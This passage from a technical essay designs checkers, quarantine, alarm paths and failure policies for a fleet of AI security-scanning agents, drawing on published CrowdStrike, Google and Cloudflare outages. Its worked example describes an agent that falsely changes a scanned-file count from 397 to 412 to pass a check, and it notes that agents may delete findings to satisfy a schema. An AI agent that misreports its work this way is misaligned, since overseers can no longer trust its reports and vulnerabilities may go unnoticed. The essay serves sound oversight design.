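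The company can respond by asking for new evidence whenever a new version changes a claim, and by keeping the first version for comparison. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a program that compares an agent's statements with receipts for its tool calls. It detects numbers that differ from the receipt, calls that never took place, and claims to have found nothing when the tool did return results. The scanner's log can serve as the receipt:

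| Change in the second version | Result of the count rule | New entries in the scanner's log | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 files scanned | pass | 15 | Accept |
| 412 files scanned | pass | none | Quarantine both versions |
| Status "partial" | pass | none needed | Accept |
| 397 files expected | pass | none | Reject, because the orchestrator's record says 412 |

The feedback should make an honest fix at least as easy as a false one. A message such as "Log shows 397 of 412 files. Scan the other 15 or report a partial result" gives the agent two acceptable options. It also makes clear that the count was checked against the log, which removes most of the reason to falsely report 412.

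Keeping the first version also protects against faulty rules. If the schema allows at most 500 findings, an agent with 600 correct ones could get its report accepted by deleting 100. With only the second version, the company would never learn about the deleted findings. The checker should therefore involve a person whenever a finding disappears between versions. Retries also need a limit, because repeated attempts make an agent more likely to invent content and because they add load when many agents retry at once.

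### Partial delivery, quarantine and escalation

Some faults affect only part of a report. If the summary is too long, the other eight fields are still usable. A missing commit makes the findings unusable, because they refer to an unknown version of the code. In the report with 397 of 412 files, the three findings may still be good, since a vulnerable library in one file is still vulnerable even if the agent skipped another. But an empty findings list is of little use unless the file count is right.

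Partial delivery can create a new error if the system removes a faulty part without leaving a trace. Suppose an agent reports one finding but omits the library's version. If the system drops the invalid entry and passes on the rest, the orchestrator receives an empty list and a status of "complete". Naik and colleagues use incomplete data as one of the five traps in their benchmark. In one scenario, a tool returns three of five orders but still gives the total as five, and the agent has to point out the gap instead of filling it. To avoid creating the same trap, the system should replace the findings list and any other field affected by the fault, here the status, with an explicit "withheld".

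When the system quarantines a report, it should store it and send the orchestrator a notice with the task, the rule that failed, the time, and the person who can release the report. The orchestrator can then record that a scan took place but its result is in doubt, instead of marking the repository as clean or the agent as unresponsive. The notice should not quote free text from the report, because that text may be the reason for the quarantine.

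Elina recommends sending a blocked handoff to a human reviewer rather than silently repairing it or letting the work continue. This can support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, though a checker alone does not make a company compliant. But in the fleet calculation, the checker rejected 134 reports a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than eleven hours. Most rejected reports should therefore go back to the agent first, and people should see only those that remain in doubt or concern something serious.

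A reviewer also needs a question they can answer, because a request like "Please check this report" invites a quick approval. A better request shows both versions next to the log and lets the reviewer choose whether to release the report, repeat the scan or report a fault in the rule.

### An alarm that always gets through

An urgent warning can't be held for retries or a reviewer. Chepuri and Srivastava address a similar problem with AuthGuard-R, their fail-closed gate for robots. A separate policy with narrow conditions still lets the robot stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a human for help. They also warn that a controller must not carry out the language model's raw instruction just because the gate has crashed. Their experiments tested whether a working gate stops unauthorized actions, but not what happens when the gate fails, so the emergency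 policy is still a proposal.

For reports, the equivalent is a short alarm message that doesn't pass through the checker. It needs only three fields, and the agent supplies just one of them:

```python
ALARMS = {"exploited_library", "exposed_password", "needs_human"}

def alarm_message(task_id, alarm):
    if not isinstance(alarm, str) or alarm not in ALARMS:
        alarm = "unreadable"
    return {"task_id": task_id, "alarm": alarm, "checked": False}
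```

The surrounding software supplies the task_id, so an agent cannot raise an alarm about the wrong repository by mistake. The function also marks every message as unchecked. If the agent sends something that isn't one of the allowed kinds, the person still gets an alarm, with the kind given as "unreadable". The first half of the test is needed because Python raises an error when a program looks up a list in a set, and an agent might well send one.

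The message can't hold a sentence, so it can't carry instructions from hostile text in a repository. An agent can use it to report a possible problem but never to declare a repository clean, so a false alarm can waste time but can't hide a vulnerability. The person who receives it can find the details in the stored report, if there is one, or in the repository.

Under this design, a person would spend 100 minutes reviewing alarms if 1% of the day's 2,000 tasks raised one and each took five minutes. An attacker could try to bury a real alarm under false ones, so the software should show one alarm per task and only count the repeats. Always delivering alarms also depends on a working connection. The software should store each alarm until someone confirms it, and send a test alarm every day so that people notice if the route has failed. Finally, the message helps only if the agent recognizes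 the danger, so the agent that misread release 2.1 as 2.4 would not have sent one.

### One report as a state machine

A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it between them. Writing the outcomes as a state machine makes it easier to see whether a report can get stuck. The time limits below are examples.

| State | Event | Next state | What the orchestrator gets |
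|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | The report arrives | Unevaluated | Nothing yet |
| Expected | The agent ends without a report | Closed | Notice that no report arrived |
| Unevaluated | The checker accepts | Delivered | The report |
| Unevaluated | The checker rejects, and a retry remains | Returned | Nothing yet |
| Unevaluated | The checker rejects, and no retry remains | Quarantined | Notice and unaffected fields |
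| Unevaluated | One minute passes without a verdict | Delivered unchecked (fail-open) or quarantined (fail-closed) | Marked report or notice |
| Returned | A new version arrives | Unevaluated | Nothing yet |
| Returned | Ten minutes pass | Quarantined | Notice and unaffected fields |
| Delivered unchecked | The repaired checker accepts | Delivered | Updated mark |
| Delivered unchecked | The repaired checker rejects | Quarantined | Withdrawal of the report |
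| Quarantined | The repaired checker accepts | Delivered | The report |
| Quarantined | Four hours pass | Escalated | Updated notice |
| Escalated | A person releases the report | Delivered | The report and the person's reason |
| Escalated | A person orders a new scan | Closed | The new task_id |

With two retries, the checker processes at most three versions. Three checks of up to a minute each and two returns of up to ten minutes each take at most 23 minutes, so by then the orchestrator has either the report or a notice about it. If the report is still in quarantine four hours later, the system prompts a person. That person may be away, so the system should prompt a second one if the first doesn't answer by a set time. An alarm message can arrive in any state and doesn't change that state.

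Suppose the report on task scan-004127 arrives at 10:00 with a status of "complete", 397 of 412 files scanned and three findings. The software records it as unevaluated. The report passes the schema but fails the count rule, so the checker stores it and returns it to the agent with the number from the log. The orchestrator still lists the repository as not yet scanned. If the agent scanned the other 15 files or changed the status to "partial", the checker would accept the new version, and the problem would be resolved within minutes.

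Instead, the agent resends the same report at 10:03 with 397 changed to 412. The two counts now agree, and a checker without access to the log would accept the report. This checker reads the log and finds no new entries. A second retry would probably just produce another number, so the company's rules allow no more retries once a claim changes without evidence, and the system quarantines both versions. The orchestrator receives a notice and the three findings, whose evidence points to real lines in the code. It can schedule those three upgrades, but it can't mark the repository as clean because the system has withheld the status and the counts.

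At 14:03, a member of the security team gets both versions and the log. If the 15 files were not scanned, she orders a new scan. But she may find that the scanner opened all 412 files and failed to log the last 15. In that case the agent's second number was right, and the log needs to be fixed before the checker rejects more correct reports.

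## What changes when a whole fleet shares one checker

The threshold calculation treated each report separately. When 200 agents depend on one checker, a single fault can leave a whole day's reports without a verdict, so the company also has to consider how many reports a failure affects at once.

### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose each of the 200 agents has its own checker. Each checker breaks down on 1% of days, stays down all day and fails independently of the others. Now suppose all the agents instead share one checker that also breaks down on 1% of days.

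| | 200 separate checkers | One shared checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without a checker on an average day | 2 | 2 |
| Days per year with at least one such agent | 316 | about 4 |
| Reports without a verdict on the worst day of a typical year | about 70 | 2,000 |

On a day when the shared checker is down, a fail-open system delivers 2,000 unchecked reports, about 40 of them bad. A fail-closed system withholds all 2,000, of which about 1,960 are sound. If a bad report is 20 times as harmful as a delayed one, failing open does as much harm as 800 delayed reports, and failing closed as much as 1,960. Under either policy, the loss is 100 times that from two separate breakdowns, but it occurs on only one day in 100. If losses simply add up, shared and separate checkers lead to the same total loss in the long run.

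The effects of unevaluated reports often depend on how many arrive at once. A security team member can examine 96 reports in a day. With separate checkers, an average day's 20 unevaluated reports take this person 100 minutes, and a day with more than 96 would occur about once in 68 years. When a shared checker fails, all 2,000 reports go unevaluated, and the same person examines 96 and leaves 1,904. Both setups average 20 unevaluated reports a day, but about 19 a day go without any check with the shared checker, compared with practically none with separate checkers.

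Other substitutes become unavailable in the same way. If two agents lose their checkers, the orchestrator can give urgent scans to the other 198, but it has no working agent to turn to when they all report through the same broken program. A software release that needs current scans of 40 repositories also has to wait for all 40 scans.

A shared checker has advantages too. Engineers maintain one program instead of 200, and people notice within minutes when the whole fleet stops, whereas one agent's broken checker might stay broken for weeks. Separate checkers also protect the fleet less than the table suggests, because they would normally run the same code with the same rules, so a rule that crashes one would crash them all.

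### Three outages that spread through data

Each customer's machine runs its own copy of CrowdStrike's security software. On July 19, 2024, an update crashed customers' Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained new patterns for detecting attacks, and a program called the Content Validator had approved it. The validator expected 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. One new pattern was the first to use the 21st, so the software tried to read past the end of its list. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed.

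The mismatch had existed since February. All earlier patterns and the 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never tried to read it. The Content Validator ran without failing but gave the wrong result, because it and the software used different definitions of the format. A failure policy for the validator would therefore not have helped.

Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, began in Service Control, the program that checks requests against permissions and quotas. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a company the outage affected, reproduces Google's full incident report. Google had released code for additional quota checks region by region, starting on May 29. The faulty part ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout. On June 12, Google's systems received a policy with blank fields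 and copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Requests failed in the meantime, so Service Control in effect failed closed. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In a shorter account, Google (2025) reports that the incident lasted three hours and did not affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources.

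Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025. One of its modules scores each request to indicate whether it comes from a bot. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, a change to database permissions filled the module's configuration file with duplicate entries, and the network sent the file to every machine. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200. The code detected this but had no way to continue without the file.

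The same bad file had several effects:

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| New version of the proxy | Visitors got error pages |
| Old version of the proxy | Every request got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Most new logins failed, but existing sessions continued |
| Email Security | Mail arrived, but the spam filter was less accurate |

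The old proxy mistakenly recorded a missing verdict as an ordinary one. When the model had not run, the score was zero, and a customer's rule couldn't distinguish that zero from one the model had calculated.

All three companies ran many separate copies of the failing software, but the copies shared data that reached them all almost at once. Google and Cloudflare already released code in stages but did not release policies and configuration files with the same care. A report checker's rules are this kind of data, so installing a copy of the checker next to each agent would not prevent a similar outage.

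| Company | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Compare the number of fields on both sides, test every field with a specific pattern, release updates in stages and give customers control over when they arrive |
| Google | Isolate each check so that requests continue if it fails, spread policy data gradually and add random delays before retries |
| Cloudflare | Release configuration in stages, keep using the last good version and choose fail-open or fail-closed for each case |

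Google and Cloudflare moved some of their checks toward failing open. This seems right for quotas and bot scores, since a few extra bots do much less harm than an unreachable website. Failing open would be a poor default for logins, however. During the outage, nobody whose login through Access failed reached the protected application. Published outages also give a biased picture of the two defaults, because customers notice at once when a service stops, while a check that quietly lets everything through may never be reported publicly.

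### What can stop the whole fleet

A bad rule can stop the fleet even if the checker is working. Suppose an engineer changes the required schema_version from 2.0 to 2.1 an hour before the agents receive their new instructions. For that hour, the checker rejects every report. A fail-open fleet stops too, because the failure policy applies only when the checker doesn't return a verdict, and a rejection is a verdict.

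If the checker returns rejected reports with its reasons, some agents will probably write "2.1" at the top and change nothing else. The reports then pass, although they still follow the old instructions. A bad shared rule can therefore make correct reports false across the fleet. Two retries per report could also raise the day's checks from 2,000 to 6,000.

The company can limit this by watching for runs of rejections. In the threshold example, the checker rejected 6.7% of reports. If rejections are independent, ten in a row would almost never happen by chance, and ten reports usually arrive in about seven minutes. After such a run, the software could stop returning reports to agents, hold them as unevaluated and call an engineer. It should not deliver them automatically, because an attacker could then bypass the checker by sending ten bad reports.

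Retries can prolong an outage after engineers have fixed its cause. Suppose each agent waits for a verdict before it starts its next scan. A scan takes about 2.4 hours, so once the checker has been down that long, all 200 agents are waiting. If each resends its report once a minute, the checker receives 200 requests a minute when it restarts, instead of the usual 1.4. If it can process only 100 a minute, the other requests time out and the agents resend them a minute later. The checker may also spend time on requests that the agents have already abandoned.

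In Google's us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed, so recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes after the main repair.

The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff. A program doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt, up to a limit, and adds a random delay so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. If 200 agents spread their next attempts over 20 minutes, the checker receives about ten a minute.

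For reports, a queue is simpler. The surrounding software stores each report once, and the checker takes the next one when it is ready, so agents don't need to resend them. After a six-hour outage, 500 reports would be waiting. A checker that handles ten a minute would need 58 minutes to clear the backlog instead of 50, because new reports keep arriving. The checker should start with the repositories where a delay does the most harm.

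A withheld report can also stop agents that do not use the checker. For example, the agent that schedules upgrades has nothing to do if the orchestrator's list is empty. A circular dependency is worse, because if an agent that repairs broken rules must send its repair report through the broken checker, the repair may never take effect.

During the November outage, a circular dependency kept some Cloudflare customers from changing their settings. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare service that distinguishes people from bots. Turnstile was down, so customers without an active session could not log in. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems also kept employees from tools they needed to fix the outage.

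Cloudflare later created backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in April 2026. The scanning fleet needs a smaller version of this, such as a way for engineers to read stored reports and change rules without going through the checker.

When all deliveries stay blocked for long, someone will want to switch the checker off, and that can be the right decision. Google recovered by bypassing its quota check, which it could do quickly because the developers had built a switch for that particular check. A switch for the entire checker is riskier because someone has to remember to turn the checker back on. The company could give each rule its own switch, have the rule turn back on automatically after four hours, and record every report delivered in that time as unevaluated.

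Attackers can also exploit a fail-closed design. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system that checks agents' actions and blocks every action if it can't renew its confirmation from a trusted service in time. An attacker who keeps that service unreachable could halt every agent in the affected zone. Sharma accepts this risk for uses such as drug dosing, where an action under an outdated policy could be worse than a halt, and recommends redundant connections, which reduce the risk but don't remove it.

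The design is a proposal, and its formal model covers one agent at a time, so it doesn't address how a hospital would cope if all its agents halted together. If the scanning fleet halted, an attacker might have a few hours in which no new findings reached the security team. The alarm message that bypasses the checker limits this advantage.

### What can go wrong while reports keep arriving

A fail-open fleet keeps working when its checker goes down, so the outage is easy to miss. With the 90% detection rate assumed earlier, four bad reports a day reach the orchestrator when the checker works and 40 when it doesn't. If nobody notices for two weeks, the orchestrator receives about 560 bad reports instead of 56. Disagreement between agents about which reports should pass won't reveal the outage, because they have all lost the same check.

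The errors can also spread beyond the reports if the agents share a memory, a store of notes that any of them can read. Suppose one agent misreads release 2.1 of a library as 2.4 and notes there that the company has already replaced the vulnerable release. Ten other agents read the note, spend less time looking for the vulnerable release, and repeat the error in their own reports.

When the checker is running again, it may reject the original report, but withdrawing that report doesn't correct the other ten. To find those ten, the company has to record which report each note came from and which notes each agent read. During an outage, the company could keep unevaluated reports out of the shared memory while still delivering them to the orchestrator. Some agents would then work with slightly older information, which is usually a minor drawback.

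Sharing a checker also makes it a more valuable target. An attacker who breaks one agent's separate fail-open checker gets about ten unchecked reports a day, but one who breaks the shared checker gets 2,000. The attacker can also use a file in one repository to crash the shared checker and let through a report from another. A team investigating the crash might examine only the first repository.

Running each check in a separate process with limits on time and memory helps whether the checker fails closed or fails open. If a report crashes the process checking it, the other agents can still use the checker.

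### Introducing new rules in stages

The outages are a reason to release rules as carefully as code. The company could apply a new rule to two agents on the first day, to 20 on the second and to all 200 on the third. A rule that rejects everything would then affect about 20 reports instead of 2,000 before someone stopped it.

Smaller faults are much harder to see this way. Suppose a new rule raises the share of sound reports that the checker rejects from 5% to 8%. Among 20 sound reports, the checker would then wrongly reject one or two instead of one. The company would need several hundred reports to detect the difference reliably, which would take weeks at 20 a day.

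A rare case may not appear in the first stage. If one report in 500 contains a null file count, the chance that the first day's 20 reports include one is about 4%. For a full day of 2,000 reports, it is about 98%. A rule that crashes on null would therefore probably pass the first stage and fail when it reached the whole fleet. Similarly, Google's staged release did not expose its fault because no region had a policy that would have made the faulty code run.

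Before the first stage, the company can also run the old and new rules on the previous day's 2,000 stored reports and compare the verdicts. If the new rules reject 60 more reports, one person can examine all 60 in five hours, and no agent has to wait. But this replay doesn't show how agents will respond to the new rejections, and it can't test a field added after those reports were written.

For some services, Cloudflare sends changes to its free customers first. The fleet could likewise start with repositories where a mistake would do little harm. But these may be small and simple, so a rule that fails on 600 findings could pass there. It would be better to include a few large repositories in the first stage and have a person watch their reports.

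The company could also run four copies of the checker, each serving 50 agents, and always keep one copy on the previous day's rules. A bad update would then leave at least 50 agents working, but an important new rule would reach those 50 agents a day late. Cloudflare uses separate copies of some services for different groups of customers.

Urgent rules create pressure to skip the stages. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind its network. According to Cloudflare, it began with a change meant to detect attacks on a newly disclosed weakness in React, a common tool for building websites. The company has since concluded that it rarely needs near-instant changes. An urgent rule could go through the fleet's stages in an hour instead of three days, but it should still go through the replay.

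### Keeping the last good rules

If the checker can't load a new set of rules, it can keep using the previous set. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now prefers it to both fail-open and fail-closed. If a bad configuration file reached the bot module today, the module would keep using the old file and fail open only if that file were also unavailable.

This works well for a malformed file, but a rule that rejects every report may load without an error. The company should therefore call a set of rules good only after it has produced the expected verdicts on test reports and rejected a normal share of reports for a day. A program can switch back automatically when that share suddenly rises.

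The company has to save the program, the configuration and the agents' instructions along with the rules. Elina argues that a test evaluates the combination of program, rules and configuration. The agents' instructions must be saved too because if the checker returns to rules for format 2.0 while the agents write format 2.1, it will reject every report again.

If the latest update to the rules closed a gap that attackers were using, an attacker who can trigger a return to the previous version can reopen that gap. Sharma addresses a related problem with outdated policies by limiting how long they may remain in use. With a renewal every 60 seconds and 500,000 actions an hour, up to about 8,194 actions could still follow an outdated policy. The scanning fleet is far slower, so a full day on the previous rules affects only 2,000 reports. A day is acceptable for most rules, but a rule that protects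 against a current attack should expire sooner.

### A default for each type of report

The company doesn't need one failure policy for the whole fleet. Suppose 200 of the day's reports concern payment code, where a bad report is 100 times as harmful as a delay, and the other 1,800 concern internal tools, where it is 20 times as harmful. If the shared checker is down for a day and 2% of each group are bad, the losses are:

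| Policy | Loss from payment code | Loss from internal tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 400 | 720 | 1,120 |
| Withhold everything | 196 | 1,764 | 1,960 |
| Withhold payment code, deliver the rest | 196 | 720 | 916 |

The mixed policy follows from the threshold rule and costs less than either uniform policy. It also leaves 200 withheld reports to review instead of 2,000, and two people could read almost all of those 200 in a day.

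The system still has to identify a report's type while the checker is down. The orchestrator can get the type from its own record of the task, which exists before the scan begins, so this works even if the report is malformed. In their design for robots, Qin and colleagues similarly adapt rules to where an action happens, since an action that is acceptable in a simulation may need approval near people.

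These losses are accurate only if a delay does the same harm however long it lasts, which may not be true in a long outage. Withholding a payment scan for an hour might be harmless, but withholding it for three days could leave a serious flaw in place. The company should therefore set a time after which a person reviews the default, instead of letting the original choice stand until the checker is repaired.

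### Test reports and alerts

A simple way to test a shared checker is to send it reports with known faults. The company could send a set every hour, with one faulty and one sound report for each rule. If the checker developed a fault that affected every report, a test would reveal it after about 83 reports at most.

The tests have to resemble real reports and cover unusual values. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases did not include a specific pattern in the 21st field, so they could not reveal that the field was missing. A good test set for the fleet would include a null file count, an empty findings list and a repository with 600 findings. Engineers can add any falsely rejected report they discover to the set.

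Test reports can also do damage. The orchestrator must not add their findings to its list, so the delivery software should recognize their task_ids and remove them after the check. The checker should treat them like any other report, since a special path would leave the normal one untested. Test reports must not change the checker's stored state either. In a checker with a circuit breaker like Maat's, whose record carried over between trials, faulty test reports sent every hour could make healthy agents look unreliable.

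Between tests, the company can monitor the share of reports that go unevaluated. If this is normally about 0.1%, or two reports a day, five within 15 minutes clearly signal trouble. A second alert should go off when verdicts stop arriving, because a checker that never starts may not record any reports as unevaluated.

The alerts have to run on separate infrastructure. Google did not post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system for posting them. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it at the same time.

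An alert also doesn't explain the failure. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November outage within three minutes, but the engineers weren't confident of the cause until about two hours later. Cloudflare's system generated a new configuration file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. The company's status page, which ran elsewhere, happened to go down too, and some engineers suspected an attack. If the fleet's checker stores the version of its rules with every verdict and failure, engineers can see immediately whether the failures began with a new version.

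### Three checkers that vote

The company could also run three checkers and reject a report only if at least two of them reject it. If each wrongly rejects a share q of sound reports and their errors are independent, the share that a vote wrongly rejects is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

The first term is the probability that exactly two checkers are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. With q = 5%, the result is 0.7%. The same formula gives the share of bad reports that a vote misses, which is 2.8% if each checker misses 10%.

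| Decision rule, with independent errors | Sound reports rejected | Bad reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three must reject | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can reject | 14.3% | 0.1% |

On the fleet's 2,000 reports, voting would reduce false rejections from 98 to about 14 and missed bad reports from four to about one. It would also reduce outages. If each checker is down on 1% of days and two are enough for a verdict, the fleet would have too few working checkers on about 0.03% of days, or about once every nine years.

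These gains depend on the checkers making errors independently, which a shared schema prevents. If the schema wrongly allows at most 500 findings, all three checkers reject the report with 600. If a bad update crashes one, it crashes the others too. Suppose 5% of bad reports have faults that all three checkers miss because of the shared schema, and the rest of their misses are independent. Each checker still misses 10% overall, but the vote misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%. If the checkers share all their errors, voting is no more accurate than a single checker and requires three times as many checks.

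Three separate teams could each write a checker and its rules from the same written description of the format. That would prevent some shared bugs, but a mistake in the description would affect all three checkers. The teams would also have to maintain three versions and investigate every case where the checkers disagree.

Checkers that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes, but a majority vote among them can give the wrong answer. Suppose one checker validates the schema, another compares the report's fields with one another, and a third compares the report with the scanner's log. If an agent reports 412 of 412 files but the log shows 397, the first two accept the report and outvote the only checker with access to the log. The company should therefore let a failed log comparison be enough to reject a report, and use voting only among checkers with access to the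 same evidence.
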